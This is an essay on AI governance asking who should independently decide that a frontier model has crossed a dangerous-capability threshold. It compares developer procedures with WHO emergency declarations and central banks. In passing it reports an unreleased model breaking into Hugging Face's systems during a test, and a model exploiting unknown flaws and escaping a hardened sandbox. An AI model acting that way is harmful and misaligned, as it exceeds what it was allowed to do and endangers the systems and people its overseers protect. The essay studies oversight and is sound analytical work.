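# Who could independently determine that an AI capability threshold has been crossed

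## What has to be decided, and who decides it today

A capability threshold is a written description of a dangerous ability that an AI model might develop, and that would trigger stronger safeguards promised by the developer or required by law. Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which also set out how they will test their models and what protections each threshold requires. These protections range from tighter security and limits on who may use the model to a halt in development. Before they apply, someone has to decide that a model has reached a threshold, and in most cases the company that built the model decides.

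METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that had published a framework by December 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, and eight contained conditions for halting development. The recurring threats are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act partly to these voluntary frameworks.

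OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) currently sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model needs safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development if it reaches Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human guidance, produce "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" (working attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about). It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

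That wording includes no score. It doesn't specify how many systems are "many" or how good a defence has to be for a system to count as "hardened". Most frameworks are similar; METR identifies only xAI and Magic as relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. OpenAI's framework accordingly treats test results as one input to a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

Setting a threshold and determining that a model has crossed it are separate jobs. The first means choosing how much risk is tolerable, usually before any model comes near the threshold, while the second means reaching a finding about one model. A parliament could reasonably set a threshold but would be very bad at determining whether a model had crossed it. Existing rules mostly leave both jobs to the developer. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define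 and assess the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI recently called for the leading developers to share thresholds and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Shared thresholds would prevent any one company from controlling the wording, but they would not settle who applies it. When the wording is as loose as "many", whoever applies the threshold also partly sets it.

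### Four acts and the bodies that can perform them

The decision has four steps. Someone gathers evidence, mainly by running evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do. Someone judges that evidence against the threshold's wording. Someone declares the result to staff, customers and governments. Then someone acts on it by holding back the release, stopping the training run or tightening security.

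One body can do all of this, but the work can also be divided. A government laboratory could run the tests, a panel of experts could judge the results, and a regulator could then declare whether the threshold has been crossed. A statute could set the consequences.

It helps to distinguish four roles: tester, adviser, auditor and deciding body. A tester produces results and may have no view on whether they show that a threshold has been crossed. An adviser gives a view, which the developer is free to ignore. An auditor checks the developer's conduct or claims against a standard, often after the event. That standard can be narrow. About once a year, for example, Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance with its own framework, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Only a deciding body has the authority to determine whether a threshold has been crossed.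 When a company reports that outsiders evaluated its model, those outsiders may all have been testers.

### Procedures inside the developers

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates a model may have reached the threshold. The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, which may include laboratory experiments or work by outside evaluators. It then sends its recommendations to the chief executive or the chief executive's designee, who makes all final decisions. The chief executive also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and may decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them and can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse.

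Nothing in this process requires outside input. Under OpenAI's framework, the company brings in independent evaluators "if we deem" that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The advisory group "may opt to" seek independent expert opinion. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. Taken literally, that would make even the internal review optional, though the wording may just be loose.

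Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, discussing whether it believes it has crossed its thresholds. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July, the company's own specialists draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and trusted outsiders usually comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They afterwards inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside management that elects members of the board. The board and the Trust must approve the decision only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway.

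Anthropic requires outside review in some cases, and its rule goes further than OpenAI's. Review is compulsory when a report covers a model that Anthropic itself has found to have crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits so much that readers could not assess the conclusions. If Anthropic finds that a model has not crossed the threshold, the rule does not require outside review, even though that is the finding outsiders would most want to check. The Trust can partly close this gap because it may request a review at any time, a power it gained in April 2026 according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

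A determination that a threshold has been crossed also triggers less at Anthropic than it once did. GovAI recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry. It says that it cannot commit to the stricter measures on its own.

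Google DeepMind also writes its own thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. In the passages of its framework that METR reproduces, the company identifies the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm and defines each level as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for one of them. The levels cover misuse, machine-learning research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR counts Google DeepMind among the companies with accountability provisions, a broad category that includes boards and third parties that monitor whether a company follows its policy. Monitoring compliance is a different task from deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

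### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level, shows how the procedure works in practice. On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

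All this happened before any determination. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that OpenAI had made a preliminary assessment and had not yet classified the model. Under the framework, work on safeguards starts when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. This provision is sensible, and any outside deciding body would want something like it.

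The model's status remained unclear for the next three and a half weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra "may meet" the threshold. The same day, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined Astra to be a Critical risk. A reader of both accounts could not have known whether OpenAI had made that determination, which is a fair argument for treating the declaration as a separate act.

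OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. This was partly because of Astra and partly because OpenAI was rebuilding its research environment after another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July.

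OpenAI made the determination on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this test, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it assembled a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

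That evidence is strong, but somebody still had to decide whether it showed that this threshold had been crossed. The threshold's wording refers to many critical systems and all levels of severity, while the expert-led results in the announcement concern a browser and an operating system. A stricter reader might have required more targets, and a more cautious one might have called the threshold crossed on 7 August. OpenAI resolved the doubt in favour of caution. It attributed the conclusion to "our investigation" and did not name the person who signed it or any outside body that shared in the determination.

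OpenAI answered two further questions itself. When a model is Critical, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped some work, continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls, and restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it named Astra Critical. Whether this complied with the rule depends on whether the new controls met a Critical standard, and OpenAI made that judgment itself. The 2025 framework also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached this level. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress, and on 1 September the company applied the two conditions from the 2025 text.

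OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the threshold and, in the same announcement, that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). In November it put a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, at the same level and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

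### Should developers decide?

The Astra case supports the argument for leaving the decision with developers. OpenAI's staff had the unreleased model, the tools to draw out its abilities and the experts to interpret the results. They reached a view after a few days of tests, and by the next day the company was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security controls. An outside body would have needed to learn that there was something to examine, get access and convene. The case also shows that a developer can reach a finding that hurts it. The finding caused delays and led to new monitoring that, by OpenAI's estimate, used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

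Liability is another reason to leave the determination to the developer. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, which makes the developer answerable when it does not. If someone else made the determination, a developer whose model then caused harm could cite the clearance in its defense. Any outside arrangement has the drawback of separating the decision from responsibility for its consequences, and a well-designed one would have to establish who is responsible for wrongly finding that a threshold has not been crossed.

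The first argument against letting a company make this finding about its own model is financial, because a company that finds it has crossed a threshold loses time and falls behind competitors. This matters even if the company acts in good faith. The wording leaves so much to judgement that a slight bias towards "not yet" can decide a close case, and the people making the decision may not notice the bias. Anthropic says in its own policy that if a careful developer pauses and others do not, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

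The party that applies the threshold also wrote its wording and can change it. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". That may have been simply an improvement, since early definitions of untested dangers are bound to need correction. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a threshold was changed to correct it or to keep a model from crossing it, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in the same weeks that a model was close to one of the framework's thresholds.

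The Astra verdict also shows less than it seems to. The public hears when a company says its model has crossed a threshold, but close calls that went the other way leave far less trace, and those are the decisions that self-interest would influence. One "yes" against OpenAI's interest, made while the company was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face break-in, is weak evidence about those decisions.

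Anthropic states in its policy that the best arrangement is probably governance by third parties rather than self-determination by developers. The third parties would decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough. Developers' greater knowledge and speed help mainly with gathering evidence and taking emergency measures, and do not give them a special claim to judge the evidence or declare the result.

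### Five tests of independence

"Independent" can mean little more than "not on the payroll". Five questions define it more precisely, and a body can do well on some and badly on others.

1. Appointment and removal: who chooses the people who decide, and can anyone who dislikes a finding dismiss them or decline to reappoint them?
2. Money: who pays, and would the body survive if the payer took offence?
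3. Access to information: does the body see what the developer's own decision-makers see, early enough to use it?
4. Freedom to publish: can it state its conclusion, including a disagreement, without the developer's consent?
5. Authority: does anything have to happen because the body has decided?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group presumably does well on access. It fails on appointment because the chief executive chooses its members every year, and on authority because the chief executive can decide without it.

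The outside reviewers that Anthropic's policy provides for are much more independent, and the criteria for choosing them are among the more careful attempts to define independence in writing. Anthropic picks the reviewers, but the Trust must approve the choice. The reviewers' revenue and success may not "depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies". The reviewing organisation, the individuals involved and anyone above them in the reporting chain may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and close personal ties to its staff also disqualify those individuals. Between them, the reviewers see the whole Risk Report, with cuts only where the law or the protection of Anthropic's legal rights requires them. They may publish their conclusions, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review, as long as they leave out confidential details.

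The reviewers have no authority to overrule Anthropic's determination. Anthropic sends them the report after the chief executive has approved it, at about the time the board receives it, and asks for public comments within 30 days. If the reviewers conclude that a model has crossed a threshold and Anthropic has concluded that it has not, the policy requires only that Anthropic let them say so.

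## How the WHO and independent central banks make comparable decisions

Some public bodies in other fields have the authority that Anthropic's outside reviewers lack. The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an outbreak an international emergency over the objections of the country where it began. Committees at the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England set interest rates that their governments sometimes strongly oppose. Like the head of an AI company, these officials apply loosely worded criteria to incomplete evidence, often quickly, and errors in either direction can do serious harm.

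### From a cluster of cases to a declaration

The WHO makes its decision under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all states. Member states adopted the latest amendments in June 2024, and the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) contains the text with the changes marked. The amended version has applied in most member states since 19 September 2025, according to the South Centre (2025), a policy organisation of developing countries. The United States started the amendment process (Burci, 2026, *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005) as amended*) but later rejected the result.

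The process normally starts with the country where an outbreak occurs. Its health authorities assess whether a suspicious event has a serious impact on public health, is unusual or unexpected, carries a significant risk of international spread, or carries a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox, require notification every time. After notifying the WHO, the government must keep sending it the available information, including laboratory results and counts of cases and deaths.

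Governments have a reason to stay quiet, because their neighbours may respond by turning away their goods and travellers. The Regulations therefore let the WHO use reports from other sources. It must put those reports to the government concerned, which has 24 hours to reply and share the available public health information. Other countries must, as far as practicable, tell the WHO within 24 hours about infected travellers or contaminated goods arriving from abroad. If a government refuses the WHO's help in assessing an event and the danger is large enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other states. But it has no right to send investigators into a country without the government's consent.

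The legal definition of an emergency is an "extraordinary event" that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths. In applying it, the Director-General must consider the information from the affected states, the four-question checklist, the advice of an Emergency Committee, the scientific evidence, and an assessment of the risks of harm to health, international spread and disruption to international traffic. The Regulations give no weights for these five elements, so the Director-General has about as much room for judgement as OpenAI's chief executive has in deciding what counts as "many hardened" systems.

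The Emergency Committee is temporary. The Director-General maintains a roster of experts, including one at the request of each state, and chooses committee members to suit the event from this roster or the WHO's other advisory panels. At least one member should be an expert nominated by an affected state. The Director-General convenes the meetings, sets the agenda and supplies the information, while the committee elects its own chair. The affected state may present its views but cannot have the meeting postponed to do so.

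The committee advises the Director-General, who "shall make the final determination". Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said at a press conference (WHO, 2022) that members normally avoid a formal vote because it would imply that they were making the decision.

An affected state gets a hearing and can delay the decision slightly, but it cannot veto it. If the state agrees with the Director-General that there is an emergency, he can declare one and ask the committee only what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, he must take the question to the committee before deciding. This is a good way to treat an objection from an interested party, and it would transfer easily to AI.

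The Director-General's authority largely ends with the declaration. He issues temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice" and which expire after three months unless he extends them. Governments can ignore them or impose harsher measures, although a country whose measures seriously disrupt international traffic has to inform the WHO within 48 hours and give its health reasons.

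The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the pandemic emergency. The emergency must be caused by a communicable disease and meet four conditions. The disease must have spread widely in several states, be exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and be causing substantial social or economic disruption. For each of these three conditions, a high risk is enough. The emergency must also require rapid, coordinated action across whole governments and societies. The "high risk" wording lets the Director-General act before the harm arrives, and a body making decisions about AI would need to be able to do the same. The amendments also asked the Director-General to develop and regularly review a method of assessing risk for these determinations. The South Centre points out that the amendments gave the WHO no new powers.

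### Ebola, COVID-19 and mpox

Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak to the WHO in March 2014. Within days, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the outbreak unprecedented, and in June it said the outbreak was out of control. The Emergency Committee first met on 6 August and found unanimously that the outbreak met the criteria for an emergency. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared one on 8 August. By then, countries had reported more than 1,700 confirmed, probable and suspected cases and over 900 deaths. In July 2015, an independent panel chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, concluded that the delay was unjustifiable.

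Nobody had consulted the experts during that delay, so they did not cause it. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press in 2015 showed senior WHO officials discussing a declaration in June 2014 and worrying that it would anger the affected countries, damage their economies and complicate the pilgrimage to Mecca. Only the Director-General can convene the committee, and the 2024 amendments did not change that. A panel that cannot convene itself is of little use when the official who can convene it doesn't want its advice. OpenAI's optional outside review has the same weakness.

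On 31 December 2019, the WHO picked up a public notice about pneumonia in Wuhan, later identified as COVID-19. It asked China the next day to verify the notice, and China replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. When the emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, its members split about evenly, according to their chair, Didier Houssin. Several thought it was too early to declare an emergency and objected that the system allowed only a yes or no. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, did not declare one then. He reconvened the committee on 30 January, when China had more than 7,700 confirmed cases and 18 other countries had also found the virus. This time the committee supported declaring an emergency, and he did so that day.

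The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, judged in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, so the split delayed the declaration by about a week. The panel was at least as critical of the many governments that spent February waiting to see what would happen. An earlier declaration would have given them more notice, but the Regulations could not have made them act on it.

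The committee on mpox, then called monkeypox, first met on 23 June 2022. In an informal count, 11 members opposed declaring an emergency and three supported it, and the committee reached a consensus against it. PAHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022) records that WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus accepted that advice. Countries had reported 3,040 cases by then. A month later the total was above 16,000, from 75 countries, with five deaths.

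The committee met again on 21 July, with 15 of its 16 members taking part. According to the WHO (2022), the members reached no consensus, and the organisation still assessed the risk as moderate worldwide and high in Europe, as it had in June. Kupferschmidt, in *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency*, reports that nine members opposed declaring an emergency and six favoured it. Tedros declared one anyway on 23 July. He went through the five elements in public, admitted that the science was "currently insufficient", and said that the outbreak met the legal criteria. The emergency lasted until 11 May 2023, according to the WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee* page.

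WHO officials denied that he had overruled anyone. They argued that a committee without a consensus had given no advice to reject. This argument is weak, given the majority of nine to six, although it follows from the committee's practice of not voting. Clare Wenham, a global health scholar at the London School of Economics, raised a more serious objection in Kupferschmidt's article. If the criteria were clearly met and the committee still could not agree, the process was inconsistent, and governments will heed a declaration only if they trust the process to work the same way each time.

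The same Director-General waited when a committee split evenly in 2020 and went ahead when a majority opposed him in 2022. He may have learned from the first case, or the evidence may have been better in the second. The Regulations contain no rule for interpreting a split, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. In his favour, he gave his reasons under each of the five headings on the day of the decision, so critics could argue with the actual decision.

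On 17 May 2026, the WHO's Director-General determined that an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda was an emergency but fell short of the new pandemic level (WHO, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). He consulted both governments first but acted before convening the expert committee, citing the need for urgent action. In remarks published three days later, he said that no Director-General had previously declared an emergency before convening a committee (WHO, 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him on both points, according to the WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026). After a further committee meeting, the WHO (2026) updated its recommendations in November.

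This was a large improvement on 2014. It also shows how much the arrangement depends on the person in charge, since Chan already had the power to declare quickly with the affected states' agreement, but waited. An AI deciding body could copy the sequence by having one official make a provisional finding and a panel review it within days, but it would be wise to let the panel start the process too.

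### The experts' interests in 2009

The WHO's worst dispute about independence concerned a declaration that critics thought it should not have made. Director-General Margaret Chan declared an emergency over H1N1 influenza on 25 April 2009 and announced a pandemic on 11 June. Several governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect once the WHO declared a pandemic, so the announcement was worth a lot of money to the manufacturers. The disease turned out milder than many had feared, and governments had doses they did not need.

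The WHO had kept the names of nearly all the committee's members secret, saying this protected them from outside pressure. In June 2010 the *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped write earlier WHO guidance on pandemics had taken money from makers of influenza drugs and vaccines. Critics also noticed that, shortly before the announcement, the WHO had removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths. The WHO released the committee members' names in August 2010, after declaring the pandemic over.

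In 2011, a review committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision, but it criticised the secrecy and the handling of declared interests. The secrecy had also made it harder for the WHO to defend the impartiality of people it would not name.

The amended Regulations improve the rules by requiring the Director-General to send all states the committee's composition along with its views, and then to make the information public. Before the July 2022 mpox meeting, an ethics officer questioned every member and adviser present about personal, professional, financial and intellectual interests, and found no conflicts. The 2009 change of wording invited the same suspicion that a developer invites when it revises a threshold while a model is approaching it.

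### Why central banks are independent

Governments let central banks set interest rates because they do not trust themselves to do it. A government facing an election gains from cheap borrowing now, while the inflation arrives later. If businesses and workers expect this, businesses raise prices and workers demand higher wages in advance, and the country gets the inflation without much of the benefit. Officials who do not need to win an election have much less reason to cut rates for short-term gain. A company with a model ready for release has a similar incentive to put immediate gains ahead of later harms.

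Economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished two kinds of central bank independence in 1994. Goal independence lets a bank choose what to aim for, while instrument independence lets it choose how to get there, mainly by setting interest rates. The Bank of England has only instrument independence. The government sets an inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets the interest rate. The Federal Reserve has some of both. Congress requires it to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and the Fed itself decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2% inflation.

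The British arrangement is the better model for AI because it separates setting the goal from deciding particular cases. It also requires a government that overrules the experts to do so openly. In extreme economic circumstances, the Treasury can take over the decision on interest rates, but only by a public order that lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it.

Four protections support the decision-makers:

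- Fixed terms. Fed governors serve for up to 14 years, and the president can remove them only for cause. The Governor of the Bank of England serves a single term of eight years, and the committee's outside members serve three years, renewable once.
- Their own budgets. The Fed pays its costs mainly from interest on the bonds it holds, so Congress does not vote on its funding each year. The Bank of England relies on its own income and a levy on banks.
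- Published minutes. The Fed releases minutes three weeks after each meeting. The Bank of England publishes its minutes with the decision and shows how each member voted.
- Statutory access to data. Both can legally require banks to hand over financial information, and in Britain refusal is a criminal offence.

These protections still depend on politicians respecting them. In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations about her mortgage applications, and she sued to keep her post. The same month, he dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the US unemployment figures, after a weak jobs report. The second dismissal may be more instructive for anyone designing an AI body, because a decision-maker with a secure job can still go wrong if someone else can punish the people who supply the numbers.

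### Two unemployment thresholds

Central banks have also set thresholds for themselves and then had to judge what crossing them meant. In December 2012, with US unemployment at 7.7%, the Fed promised to keep interest rates near zero at least until unemployment fell to 6.5%, provided that its inflation forecast stayed at or below 2.5% and the public's long-term inflation expectations stayed stable. In August 2013 the Bank of England similarly promised not to raise rates at least until unemployment had fallen from 7.8% to 7%.

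The Bank attached three conditions, any of which would cancel the promise. Two concerned inflation. The third applied if the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, a separate committee from the one that made the promise, judged that low rates were endangering the financial system and that no other authority could contain the danger.

Both banks described these figures as thresholds, not triggers. Crossing one would start a discussion about raising rates but would not commit the bank to raising them. This mattered because unemployment fell much faster than expected. The Bank of England had forecast that it would not reach 7% until 2016. By January 2014 the official figure was 7.1%, and in February the Bank replaced the threshold with a broader judgement of the economy's spare capacity. The Fed dropped its figure in March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%.

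Unemployment soon fell below both old thresholds, but neither bank thought the economy was ready for higher rates. The Fed first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was about 5%. The Bank of England cut its rate in 2016 and did not raise it until November 2017, when unemployment was 4.3%. The unemployment rate had been a poor guide to what the banks cared about. In the United States, many people had stopped looking for work and no longer counted as unemployed. In Britain, employment recovered while productivity and wages stayed weak.

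So independent experts also rewrite a threshold as they get close to it. The two banks were probably right to do so, since raising rates on schedule because of a bad indicator would have done real damage. Neither bank had a product launch that depended on the revision, and outsiders could follow the change. Statistical agencies outside the banks published the unemployment rate every month, and the banks explained the revision in public. At the Fed, Narayana Kocherlakota voted against the new wording and put his reasons on record.

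Nobody argued about whether unemployment had reached 7%, only about what should follow. When an AI capability threshold contains no figure, people can also disagree about whether it has been crossed. A numerical threshold would settle that argument but might measure the wrong thing, as these two thresholds did.

### How independent are they?

Funding is the WHO's weakest point. Its budget has shrunk by around 21%, or nearly a billion dollars, Switzerland's health minister said in CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026). The United States gave notice of withdrawal in January 2025 and owes about $260 million in dues. Unpaid contributions from all members came to nearly $360 million at the end of 2025, according to allAfrica's *WHO Assembly Opens Under Shadow of Ebola, Hantavirus and Funding Cuts*. The WHO is also funded by the states whose outbreaks it judges.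 The central banks have no comparable funding problem. The scores below rate the Director-General's emergency decision and the two banks' interest rate decisions on the five tests of independence.

| Test | WHO | Federal Reserve and Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Partial. Member states elect the Director-General for five years, renewable once. He chooses the committee for each event. | Strong. Politicians make the main appointments, but terms are fixed and removal is difficult. |
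| Money | Weak. It depends on the states it judges, and some withhold payment. | Strong. Neither needs an annual vote of funds. |
| Access to information | Partial. States have 24-hour duties to report and reply, but the WHO cannot enter a country uninvited. | Strong. They can compel banks to supply data and also use public statistics. |
| Freedom to publish | Strong on the decision. Some information from states stays confidential until there is a declaration or evidence of wider danger. | Strong. They publish minutes and dissents without anyone's consent. |
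| Authority | Partial. The determination is final, but the recommendations that follow are voluntary. | Strong. The banks carry out their own decisions. |

A designer could copy the terms of office, the budgets and the publication rules. It would be harder to copy the circumstances in which these bodies work:

- Many separate sources of data. Hospitals, laboratories, foreign governments and aid groups can all detect an outbreak. Central banks can compare official statistics with tax receipts, market prices and business surveys. If one source is wrong or someone suppresses it, others often show the problem.
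- Established disciplines. Epidemiologists and economists disagree constantly, but they share definitions and methods that took decades to develop. Universities and public agencies also train enough of them to fill a committee without recruiting from the bodies under judgement.
- Practice. The two rate-setting committees each hold eight scheduled meetings a year, and later data show how well they did. The WHO has declared an emergency only about once every two years since 2009, which may be one reason its decisions look less consistent.
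- A legal mandate. A treaty or statute names who decides, so a government that dislikes the answer has to argue with the decision and cannot easily deny the body's right to make it.
- Subjects that seldom control all the evidence. China could delay its reply to the WHO in January 2020, but it could not stop Thailand from finding an infected traveller on 13 January. A government cannot hide a rise in prices from the people paying them. An unreleased AI model can stay entirely on its developer's computers, where outsiders may not even know that there is something to test.

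## A worked case: Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders see test results from models it had not released. METR twice examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research enough to matter under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first time, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the evidence. The second time, it found that Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold the company had publicly said it was below. Five days after METR published that view, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

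### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at two years of AI progress in one year. If AI does much of the work of building better AI, models could become dangerous faster than anyone can prepare for them.

To apply that threshold, someone has to decide how much progress an ordinary year contains. AI research has no natural unit of progress, and every developer has fast and slow periods. The same year can look like a doubling of the pace or unremarkable, depending on which period is chosen as the baseline.

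Under the policy, the assessor must also judge how much of the progress is plausibly due to AI, since a company could double its pace by hiring more researchers or buying more chips. "Plausibly" is a low standard of proof, but the assessor still has to estimate what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe.

Finally, the threshold applies if Anthropic "observe or expect" progress at that rate, so the company can meet it by forecasting a doubling before any model has produced one. This makes sense for a warning, since safeguards take time to build. But a finding can then depend on the company's training plans and private forecasts, which are even harder for an outsider to check than a test score.

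### The February report and a survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It used AI research as an early proxy for the other sciences and argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace Anthropic's entry-level researchers. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy to show whether this was true, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

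METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, released in May, is largely a critique of that survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Respondents would have chosen it whether they thought the chance was 40% or zero, so even 16 answers of "Unlikely" couldn't show that the risk was very low.

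The survey's framing could also have pushed answers downwards. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the crucial table had a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people still chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so. METR read only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But because Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers, the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring.

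METR's other main objection was to the argument itself, because ruling out full automation was not enough. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction of research. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research between the two reports, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026). METR had sent the company its list of disagreements on 25 March and may have influenced the change.

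METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had run its own tests of the model, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A deciding body would need to be able to do the same, accepting a conclusion provisionally while asking for better evidence.

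The review took about seven weeks. METR received a confidential supplement on 6 March and delivered its final text on 27 April, while the public was already using Opus 4.6. The review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. Anthropic could veto publication, but it did not do so or remove anything. METR described these terms as a pilot and wanted to narrow them. It produced a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted survey response. METR also recommended tracking more direct signs of acceleration, such as research spending and improvements in algorithmic efficiency, and by the autumn it was looking at such data.

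### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that Anthropic had no plans to release. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic seemed less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests no longer separated one model from the next.

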